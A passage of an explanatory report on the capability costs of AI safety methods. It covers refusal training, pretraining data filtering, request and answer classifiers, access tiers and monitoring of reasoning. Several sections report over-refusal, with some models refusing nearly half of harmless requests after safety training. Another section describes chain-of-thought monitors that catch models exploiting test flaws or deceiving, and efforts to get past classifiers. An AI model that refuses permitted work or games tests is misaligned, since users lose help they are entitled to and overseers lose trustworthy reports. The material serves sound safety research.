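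With supervised fine-tuning, projection removed about three quarters of the average capability loss, but the model scored 2.5 points worse on StrongReject. With DPO, projection removed nearly all of the loss, but the model scored almost 12 points worse. The DPO comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better method from the effect of a less safe model.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise ten tests, four of them safety tests, in a single "average gain". For Llama trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, it is 19.7 percent without projection and 33.0 percent with it. The figure averages relative changes, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. The version without projection answered 0.28 percent of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, and the version with it answered 3.28 percent. Leaving out SimpleQA reverses the ranking, with an average gain of 31.4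 percent without projection and 28.6 percent with it. The researchers advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

The method also protects only the abilities that the developer chooses. In a trial on Qwen2.5 7B, the model scored 1.9 percent on SimpleQA when the method used only the examples of helpful answers, compared with 3.3 percent before safety training. With only the truthfulness examples, it scored 3.2 percent, but its IFEval score was 1.5 points lower than after ordinary DPO. Measurements of capability loss under such a method should include abilities that the developer didn't choose to protect.

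Projection lengthened supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Fine-tuning took 4 hours 5 minutes with the older remedy, which mixes in 10,000 general examples. The developer pays for the extra training time once, and it does not make the model more expensive to use.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, so the model learns mostly from answers it wrote itself. They begin with a short warm-up on 100 prompts, in which the model learns to assess a request, explain why it is harmful, refuse it and suggest a safe alternative. They then test the model on a large pool of prompts, drop those it already handles well and favour those of moderate difficulty.

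In the main stage, the model answers each prompt several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. Another model, GPT-4o, scores four things in each response to a harmful prompt:

- whether the reasoning assesses the danger
- whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content
- whether the two agree
- whether the answer offers useful advice

The same training steps include mathematics and coding problems, to preserve reasoning. If the safety gradient gₛ works against the reasoning gradient gᵣ, the computer replaces it with

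gₛ′ = gₛ − [(gₛ · gᵣ) ÷ |gᵣ|²] gᵣ.

If the two gradients don't conflict, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged. Orthogonal gradient projection, by contrast, removes any overlap, even where a safety step would have improved the protected ability.

SAVeR² calls all these rewards verifiable, but the term usually means something narrower. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for simple deterministic checks that need no large model, such as running a program to see whether it works. The mathematics and coding rewards meet that definition, but GPT-4o's safety scores do not. If GPT-4o gives higher scores to overcautious answers, the model being trained learns to be overcautious.

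The results on general tests look very good. The safety average covers several tests, and the general average covers five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge:

| DeepSeek model | Safety average, before and after | General average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0, 82.7 | 45.9, 47.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 44.0, 92.8 | 65.5, 64.8 |
| 14 billion parameters | 65.8, 94.3 | 73.4, 73.8 |

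One question on AIME moves the general average by 0.7 points, so these changes are too small to interpret. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but their main comparison for it includes only one capability test, MMLU, on which its score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. If they used all 14,042 questions, that fall is about three standard errors and probably real.

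Safety training increased over-refusal much more than it reduced reasoning ability. Before the training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of the harmless requests in three tests. Afterwards it refused 47.7 percent, or 22.3 percent if the training also included harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter scores in the table appear to come from the version trained without those harmless requests, because the two sets of results match exactly on two safety tests. The version that kept almost all its reasoning ability therefore refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Reasoning scores alone would have shown almost no loss from safety training.

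The gradient correction contributed little. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 percent on MATH-500 before safety training, 93.1 percent after training with the correction, and 90.6 percent after training without it. Plain fine-tuning on refusals has lowered other models' scores on the same test by tens of points. Training on the model's own answers may therefore protect capability more than the correction does, which would fit Xie and colleagues' explanation.

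Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, also train on the model's own answers, but without calculating gradients. In each round they make 30 slightly altered copies of the model, score the copies' answers, and move the model's parameters towards those of the best-scoring copies. Each update also pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. With only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, the method reduced VibeThinker-3B's unsafe responses from 15.4 to 9.9 percent. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0 to 92.5 percent, a difference of one problem. If we treat the two scores as independent, a test of this size could by chance miss a real loss of about 5 points.

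Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each version only once, did not measure over-refusal properly, and used the same Claude model to judge answers during training and in the final test. The reinforcement-learning model they used for comparison lost 5 points in mathematics and became hardly any safer, but its training used different prompts and 19,200 generated answers instead of 90,000. They accept that the comparison can't show which method is better.

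### Building safety in earlier

A developer can also teach safe behaviour before the model learns to follow instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. About 1 percent of one model's training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems face a dilemma and behave well. When given dilemmas with two possible actions, the model trained without these documents chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with them. On dilemmas from sources that had not inspired any of the documents, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. Much of the difference remained after both models received the same instruction and preference training.

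The average score over seven tests fell from 49 to 45 percent, which the researchers call a minimal loss of capability. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks and offers two answers to each question, accuracy fell from 66 to 55 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The score on IFEval did not change.

Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining reduced the average loss to 2 points. But MMLU scores fell from 53 to 47 percent in both late versions, compared with 51 percent when the documents were present throughout. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't have the computing budget to repeat the runs, each of which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The experiment measured safety by how a model chooses between two described actions, not by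 whether it refuses dangerous requests, so the capability it lost per point of safety gained isn't comparable with the figure for refusal training.

*Safety Mid-Training* adds a training stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. It starts with 185,000 prompts, about a quarter of them harmful. For each prompt, the pretrained model writes a structured note on the goal, relevant facts, constraints and possible consequences, followed by a chain of reasoning and an answer. A larger model rejects poor examples, and the pretrained model continues training on the rest.

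For Qwen3 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 25.4 to 4.9 percent, while the average on general tests rose from 70.3 to 77.1. For Qwen3 1.7B, the general average rose from 29.8 to 58.6. The safety examples can hardly explain the higher general averages, because three quarters of the prompts are ordinary tasks and the comparison model is a raw pretrained one that has not yet learned to answer questions in the expected form.

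The comparison after instruction tuning is fairer. Qwen3 8B, mid-trained on a balanced mixture of safety and general examples, averaged 78.1 on the general tests. The strongest version without mid-training averaged 78.3, so there was no measurable loss. Harmful requests succeeded in 3.4 percent of cases with mid-training and 10.5 percent without it. The balance of the data mattered a great deal. When the researchers mid-trained Qwen3 4B on harmful prompts alone, no harmful request succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general performance fell.

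This study also gives some evidence on whether training on unfamiliar text causes the loss of capability. Before instruction tuning, Qwen3 models trained on examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within about a point of those trained on examples they had generated. Llama 3.2 1B did much worse with Claude's examples, averaging 22.1 on the general tests, compared with 29.4 with its own examples and 23.6 before mid-training. A match between the data and the model may therefore matter for some models and hardly at all for others.

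Mid-training may also save developers from repeating safety training. When safety prompts were left out of later reinforcement learning, the safety score of an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model fell by 13.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the mid-trained one.

### Safe partial answers instead of refusals

All of this assumes that a safe response to a dangerous request is a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, using a method it describes in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. Someone who asks how much electrical energy it takes to light a firework may be planning a display or building a bomb. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to classify the question as harmful or harmless, and then either refuses or answers in full.

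OpenAI instead scores the answer itself, with a reward that is roughly

reward = helpfulness × safety.

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, and so earn 0.1. A safe answer that explains the general principles and points to professional standards might score 0.6 for helpfulness and earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

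This should reduce over-refusal, but any cost may then take the form of less informative answers, which pairwise judging can detect and XSTest can't.

### How far to trust the small figures

As with SafeChain, two studies found very different losses in capability after training on the same dataset, STAR-1. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, s1.1-7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 81.4 to 54.3 percent. In SAVeR², a DeepSeek model of the same size lost 2.4 points on the same test, from 92.8 to 90.4. Both models descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and the DeepSeek model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so the examples were probably closer to what it had already been trained on. Differences in training settings and marking may also have contributed.

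Researchers who present a new method also benefit if ordinary training appears to do a lot of damage and their version very little. This can affect the results even when they are honest, because they naturally spend more time tuning their own method than its rivals. One weak rival is the light fine-tuning that taught s1.1-7B nothing about refusing. Another is STAIR, an earlier safety method that cut Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score from 64.3 to 27.0 in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A drop that large may come from using the method under unsuitable conditions. These comparisons may therefore overstate the losses from older methods and understate those from new ones.

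Few studies report enough to rule out chance. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Latif and colleagues give confidence intervals for safety but not for mathematics, where their model solved one fewer problem. Most of the other experiments used a single training run for each version.

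Even so, the evidence shows that safety training doesn't always make a model much less capable. Different teams, using different methods, have made small models much safer with little or no measured loss on general tests. The evidence that such training has no drawbacks is weaker, because trained models often refuse more harmless requests and many studies don't measure this.

There is least evidence about the models that new laws would most affect. Nearly all the recent experiments use models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger, but it was released in January 2025, and the best models have improved greatly since then. Leading developers also spread safety training over a much longer process than these experiments do.

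Comparing a current leading model with its helpful-only version would be more informative and would require no new training. Such versions exist, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes using them to test for dangerous capabilities.

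## What other ways of making a model safer cost

A rule that requires a burdensome method is hard to defend if a less burdensome one would make models just as safe, and a court may well ask whether lawmakers considered the alternative. Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, have separate filters check each conversation, keep the model's written reasoning readable, or reserve the riskiest capabilities for approved customers. These methods burden different people in different ways, and benchmark scores measure only part of that burden.

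### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

A model that has never read about a dangerous subject should be hard to trick or retrain into explaining it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

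Their filter flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers. The strict version deletes all flagged documents, which were 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. In the milder version, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless.

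Filtering with the word list alone removes a lot of ordinary biology. Its entries include "firefly luciferase", a light-producing enzyme that laboratories use routinely. On one set of labelled documents, the list flagged 98 percent of the material the researchers wanted to remove, but that material made up only 44 percent of everything it flagged.

These are the results for the unfiltered model and three of the filtered ones:

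| Filter | Dangerous-knowledge score (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.66 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Word list throughout | 29.90 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 30.38 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 30.50 | 43.91 | 57.37 |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on the dangerous-knowledge questions, so the filters removed roughly two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Filtering with the word list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, almost three standard errors if the score covers all 14,042 questions. Adding the classifier in the final phase avoided nearly all of that loss, and the dangerous-knowledge score was only half a point higher, although chance differences between training runs may have contributed to these results.

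Almost all of the 1.8-point gain in the third row comes from Lambada, the word-prediction test. The filtered models' scores on that test ranged from 47 to 54 percent, so the higher averages don't show that filtering improves a model.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate the extra computation at 0.83 percent of the training run when the classifier is used throughout and 0.61 percent when it is used only in the final phase. Building the filter accounted for about 70 percent of the larger figure, so a developer who could reuse an existing filter would need much less extra computation.

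The percentage also depends on the size of the model, because scanning a given body of text takes the same computation whatever model the developer trains on it. With the same data, the 0.83 percent would be about 0.08 percent for a model ten times as large and about 8 percent for one a tenth the size. To apply the filter to a model that already exists, the developer would have to repeat the whole pretraining run, which would take far more computation than the filtering itself.

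People who work in the filtered field probably lose the most. The researchers tested school and college biology separately but left out virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous-knowledge questions. A vaccine researcher might therefore notice a loss that none of the general tests would detect.

Anthropic has run similar experiments on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one filtered and one not. A small language model scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. Filtering at the threshold they chose lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a drop equal to a third of the model's advantage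 over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, science, prose and code didn't fall significantly. The mathematics results were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so this is a weak test of what filtering would do to a model with expert knowledge. Stricter filtering mainly hurt the model's performance in chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues also added a more expensive classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a second check, but that didn't help either. It was the best at sorting artificial test documents, yet the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one. They don't report how much text they removed or how much computation the filtering took.

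Filtering also has limits that cost figures don't show. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. And filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from being abusive, because abuse takes no specialised knowledge.

### Filters on requests and answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use other, usually smaller, models to check each conversation. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers, because it generates their training examples from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the model writes it, and either can block the exchange. The model keeps all its knowledge and skills, but the classifiers block some answers and use additional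 computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 4 more refusals in every 1,000 requests. They also increased the computation needed to answer users by 23.7 percent.

The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most often. These classifiers, which targeted chemical weapons, wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26 percent of those in the harder GPQA. A research chemist might be refused daily, while someone asking for homework help would rarely be.

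The study's best-known safety result also comes from a different system than its cost figures. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past an early prototype, which refused far more requests than the later version. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38 points and the 23.7 percent on the later version, so only that version's safety result can fairly be compared with them. In automated tests, the later version refused over 95 percent of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers.

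The successor works in two stages. As the model writes, a simple formula called a linear probe uses the model's internal numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model has already calculated those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, as it did for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block it.

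Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems:

| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | Production requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050 |

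According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds roughly 1 percent to computation, and its refusal rate of 0.05 percent is 87 percent lower than the original's. The saving in computation looks right, because if the last generation added about 24 percent, 3.5 percent of that is a little under 1 percent.

The claim about refusals is weaker. It compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from the 2025 study, but the newer study measured only 0.073 percent for the previous generation, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refused more than the two intermediate ones, a trade-off for being much cheaper to run. Red-teamers, people paid to look for weaknesses, found fewer serious ones in the final system than in the previous generation, so the savings don't seem to have come from weaker protection.

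Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05 percent as a share of all requests, though Anthropic describes it as the rate on harmless ones. It therefore includes requests that the filter was right to block, and is an upper limit on the share of traffic that it wrongly blocks. The researchers measured it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the 1 percent figure for computation assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4.

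The percentage depends on which model the filter guards, because it compares the filter's running cost with the model's. If the same filter guarded a model that cost a fifth as much to run, the figure would rise from 1 percent to about 5. A uniform duty to run such a filter would therefore raise running costs by a larger percentage for providers of small, cheap models. The duty would achieve little for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

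### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

A second model can check a reasoning model's written thinking for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it exploited a flaw in a test. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that saw only the model's actions and answers.

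A large model can do more of its work in internal calculations hidden from the monitor. A smaller model that reasons at greater length can be about as capable, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model has a drawback that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax", a term it uses for two different amounts. One is the extra computation the smaller model needs to match the large one. The other is the capability the developer gives up by not spending that computation on longer reasoning by the large model.

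In an invented example, a large model that reasons briefly solves 70 percent of a set of tasks using 10 cents' worth of computation per task. A small model needs 25 cents' worth per task to match it. The monitorability tax of using the small model is then 150 percent, measured in computation. If the large model could solve 73 percent of the tasks with 25 cents' worth per task, the tax at equal computation is 3 percentage points. Both figures describe the same choice, so anyone quoting a monitorability tax has to say which measure they used.

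OpenAI studied the trade-off by training a series of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold. It tested each at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor at equal capability in science, mathematics and programming. OpenAI calls the capability loss small but gives no general figure for it. It trained each model only once, and one middle-sized model didn't fit the trend. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which customers would notice if a small model had to reason much longer.

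Developers may be able to get readable reasoning with less computation. OpenAI found that asking the model afterwards how it reached its answer usually helped the monitor, and a developer could limit this to suspicious cases. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose a separate training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this training restored most or all of the monitors' lost performance. If it works on leading models, developers could do much of the extra computation once, during training, instead of for every answer.

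Readable reasoning prevents harm only if the developer runs a monitor on it and somebody acts on what the monitor finds.

### Restricting who can use a capability

Access tiers leave the capability in the model but let only approved customers use it. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, the first of its models at that level. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

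Vetting lets the developer check who is asking, but the customer has to apply and wait, and may not be eligible. Legitimate defenders who aren't approved, like the students in Campbell and colleagues' study, don't get the help that an approved security team does.

If both access tiers run on the same underlying model, the developer can also measure how much capability the public tier loses by comparing it with the approved tier. Suppose the approved tier completes 60 out of 100 defensive security tasks and the public tier completes 45. Defenders without approval lose 15 percentage points, while approved customers and those who never do such work lose nothing. An average over all customers would make this loss look negligible, so the developer should also report how many people apply, how many it turns away and how long approval takes.

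Access tiers could complement pretraining removal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's parameters private could give trusted users a database of the sensitive knowledge the model lacks. Those users would regain much of the lost knowledge without anyone having to train a second model.

### When users can't see the restriction

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that limited its usefulness for developing leading language models, such as in requests about building pretraining systems or designing specialised chips. The company disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its testing and safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's reasons, which were that recent models can speed up their own development and that its terms already barred customers from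 building competing models with Claude.

Most of the anger arose because users couldn't see the limits. As Futurism reported, researchers accused Anthropic of secretly making the model worse for them, and the research firm SemiAnalysis said the filters were already affecting its work on running models efficiently. One researcher at the start-up Prime Intellect felt that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

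The day after the release, Anthropic told Wired that it would make the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes this as a retreat only from the secrecy. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomes the change but says it would be much better to drop these restrictions altogether.

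Counting refusals does not detect a hidden reduction like this. Suppose a model attempts all 200 requests for software to train language models, but the limit reduces the share of its programs that work from 80 percent to 50 percent. Its refusal rate is zero with or without the limit. General benchmarks would not show the loss either, unless they included requests that trigger the limit.

Some safeguards make a model give weaker answers instead of refusing. The developer can measure the loss by switching the safeguard off and running the same tasks again. Outsiders can look for a gap by disguising the purpose of a task. They might ask for a program that divides a calculation among many processors, once for a weather forecast and once for training a language model, and compare how often each version works. If the two tasks are equally difficult, a consistent gap would suggest a hidden limit.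 Without such a check, an evaluator could mistake a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability, so anyone who asks a developer how much capability its safeguards remove should also ask for a list of every safeguard of this kind.

### The costs side by side

| Route | Kind of cost | Size | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing biological material from pretraining data (O'Brien and colleagues) | General test scores; extra training computation | Average between 0.5 points lower and 1.8 higher; 0.6 to 0.8 percent with the classifier | Developer, once; users who need the removed knowledge |
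| Removing weapons material from pretraining data (Chen and colleagues) | General test scores | No significant loss at the chosen threshold | Mainly users in chemistry and biology if the filter is too strict |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | Refusals; computation for every answer | 0.38 points more; 23.7 percent more | Whoever pays for the computation; chemists in particular |
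| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues; Anthropic) | Refusals; computation for every answer | 0.05 percent of requests; about 1 percent more | Whoever pays for the computation; users with wrongly blocked requests |
| Readable reasoning from a smaller model (OpenAI) | Extra computation, or slightly lower capability; waiting time | "Small" capability loss, with no general figure | Developer and users, with every answer |
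| Access tiers | Lost capability; time and effort of vetting | Depends on who needs the capability and lacks approval | Legitimate users without approval; developer |
| Hidden limits, as first applied to Claude Fable 5 | Worse answers without a refusal | Invisible in refusal counts | Users with affected requests, here AI researchers |

The table can't show which method has the smallest downsides for a given level of safety, because the studies measured safety in different ways. The two pretraining studies tested a model's knowledge, while the classifier studies tested how well a system blocks attempts to extract dangerous answers. OpenAI measured whether a monitor can identify what a model is doing. Access tiers reduce the number of people who can misuse a capability, but they don't limit what an approved person could do with it.

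Even the two pretraining studies used different selections of dangerous questions and models that started with different amounts of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues come closest to a comparison at equal safety, because their filters produced dangerous-knowledge scores less than a point apart. To compare a filter with refusal training in the same way, researchers would have to apply each to the same model and attack both versions with equal effort.

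## Testing whether one family's figure holds for others

A measurement of how much capability one developer's models lose to safety training applies to other developers' models only if the training affects them in much the same way. Two recent studies each tested several model families under one protocol and found large differences. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, published in August 2026, compares how much usefulness four families lose in English and in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) reports the results of giving models from three developers nearly the same safety training.

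### Four families in six languages

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter tested models with 27 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared each official model with a copy that a third party had modified to remove its refusals. Making such a copy requires no further training. Someone finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that best separates harmful from harmless requests, then alters the parameters so that the model can no longer use it.

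The researchers drew 100 harmless requests each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard set. GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, giving 1,800 prompts including the English originals. GPT-5-mini compared the two answers to each prompt in both orders and judged which was more helpful.

The Safety Cost is the win rate of the copy without refusals, not a number of points lost on a benchmark. Below 50 percent, the judge preferred the official model overall. These are averages over the three sets of requests:

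| Model | Safety Cost in English (%) | Average in the other five languages (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning switched off | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

The paper concludes that safety training consistently reduces capability more in other languages than in English, but the difference is clear only for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3.3's difference could easily be due to chance, and Qwen3's has the opposite sign. Anyone generalizing from Qwen2.5 would therefore have been wrong even about Qwen3, Alibaba's next generation of models.

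### How far the comparison models can be trusted

Removing refusals can damage a model, so Yoon and colleagues ran several checks, including ordinary multilingual tests of both versions. The edited copies of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 scored less than a point below the official models on average, but those of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 scored almost 4 points lower.

That damage probably explains part of Gemma 3's very low English Safety Cost of 17.5 percent. The judge likely often preferred the official model because the copy had become worse at answering. Taken literally, the figure would mean that safety training made the answers to borderline requests much more helpful, which is less likely.

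The difference between languages is more reliable, because damage that is equal in every language largely cancels out. Gemma 3's copy lost somewhat more ability in the other languages than in English. This should have made it win less often in those languages, so the true gap may be larger than 19.3 points.

The researchers also compared the models on 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger any safety behaviour. Gemma 3's gap between languages fell to 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so most of the gap comes from requests that sound sensitive. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced the gaps to 13.3 and 8.0 points, so longer answers explain some of the difference, but not most of it.

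Three native speakers, of English, Korean and Chinese, each judged about 100 pairs. When both the person and GPT-5-mini picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93 percent of the time. A second model, GPT-5.2, gave nearly the same win rates on a sample.

The most convincing check compared two training runs rather than a released model and its edited copy. Yoon and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3 8B twice on the same 60,000 general examples in the six languages. One run also included 20,000 more general examples, and the other included 20,000 English safety examples. The Safety Cost was 57.9 percent in English and averaged 41.6 percent in four of the other languages. They couldn't test Korean because both trained models wrote it brokenly. Comparing the released Qwen3 32B with its edited copy gave 57.4 percent in English and an average of 47.9 percent in the same four languages.

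This agreement suggests that editing didn't create Qwen3's pattern. But the researchers had the resources to train only one family, Qwen3, and they acknowledge that it was the one whose pattern was the opposite of their main finding. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 haven't been checked this way.

### Different safety gains behind the figures

Even with undamaged copies, the four figures would not be comparable, because the copies differ so much in safety. On 315 harmful requests in English, the edited Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent for the official model. The edited Llama 3.3 did so 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for the official model. The measured safety gain was therefore 78 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 23 for Llama 3.3.

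Llama 3.3's Safety Cost may be close to 50 percent only because its edited copy kept much of the safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that the evidence that refusal occupies an identifiable part of a model comes from particular families and kinds of attack. The same editing method may work well on one family and only partly on another.

Yoon and colleagues say Qwen3's figures are low outside English because its safety training often doesn't take effect there. If a model doesn't detect that a request is sensitive, it answers normally and the user loses nothing, but the same failure could let harmful requests through. The safety results only partly support this explanation. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 10.2 percent of harmful requests in Korean and 6.7 percent in English, but the rate was also 6.7 percent in Thai and only 3.5 percent in Chinese. A low figure can mean that the training is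 well designed or that it isn't working, so researchers should report the safety gain separately for every language.

The kind of loss also differed. On the hard set, most of it came from refusals. On XSTest and the full OR-Bench, the two versions refused almost equally often in most cases, and the judge's preferences depended mainly on how practical and complete the answers were.

### One recipe on three developers' models

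Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag at ETH Zurich built a large set of safety examples by replacing the dangerous words in English requests with labelled blanks. A model translated the resulting templates and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless words, producing pairs of requests in 44 languages with similar wording but different intent.

They fine-tuned each model on these examples mixed with general instructions. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) on answers the model had written itself. The models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, were two versions of Apertus (which ETH Zurich helped develop), Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta's Llama 3.1.

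The table shows results before and after both stages. The first two columns cover up to 60 languages, while OR-Bench is in English:

| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | OR-Bench requests refused (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3, 1.4 | 10.3, 6.3 | 82.6, 34.6 | 61.6, 61.7 | 63.3, 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3, 1.3 | 23.2, 6.0 | 83.2, 38.4 | 70.2, 64.0 | 80.2, 72.4 |
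| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5, 2.9 | 2.7, 19.8 | 52.5, 49.8 | 67.1, 62.3 | 83.0, 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9, 2.0 | 4.5, 5.3 | 4.6, 24.8 | 72.0, 63.6 | 84.0, 68.5 |

All four models ended up answering fewer than 3 percent of the harmful requests. But Olmo 3 refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before, while both versions of Apertus refused fewer. The harmless set probably overstates over-refusal, because human raters agreed with only 65 percent of its "harmless" labels. Still, the disputed labels can't easily explain why refusals of the same requests rose for Olmo 3 and fell for Apertus.

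The training differed slightly between models. Apertus was trained on the full mixture of about 2.3 million examples, and the other two on a sample of 400,000. The DPO stage also used answers that each model had generated itself. But Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 had the same sample and settings in the first stage, and Olmo 3 still ended with nearly four times Llama 3.1's rate of over-refusal.

The losses on MMLU and GSM8K may not come from the safety examples. General instruction examples made up almost three quarters of the training signal, and Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of those examples lowered the mathematics scores. One of their experiments supports this. Fine-tuning the pretrained Apertus 1.5 on the safety data alone gave 66.8 percent on GSM8K, while the full mixture gave 58.0. For the original Apertus, the two results were almost equal.

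### Why the cost differs between developers

Model size is the most obvious reason one family's figure might not hold for another. Preference training lowered the scores of Anthropic's small models in 2022 but not those of its largest ones, and Young's theory predicts that part of the loss shrinks as models grow. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach a similar level of safety. The larger models also struck a better balance between harmful answers and false refusals. Those models are now old, but the finding shows that one data mixture may not suit every size, even within a family.

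Comparing two sizes of a model reveals little about how much safety training reduces capability. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, Apertus 70B refused 5.3 percent of the harmless requests, while the 8B model refused 10.2 percent. The 70B model also answered more of the translated harmful requests, 13.0 percent compared with 10.1 percent. It may just be more permissive, and neither result includes a comparison model.

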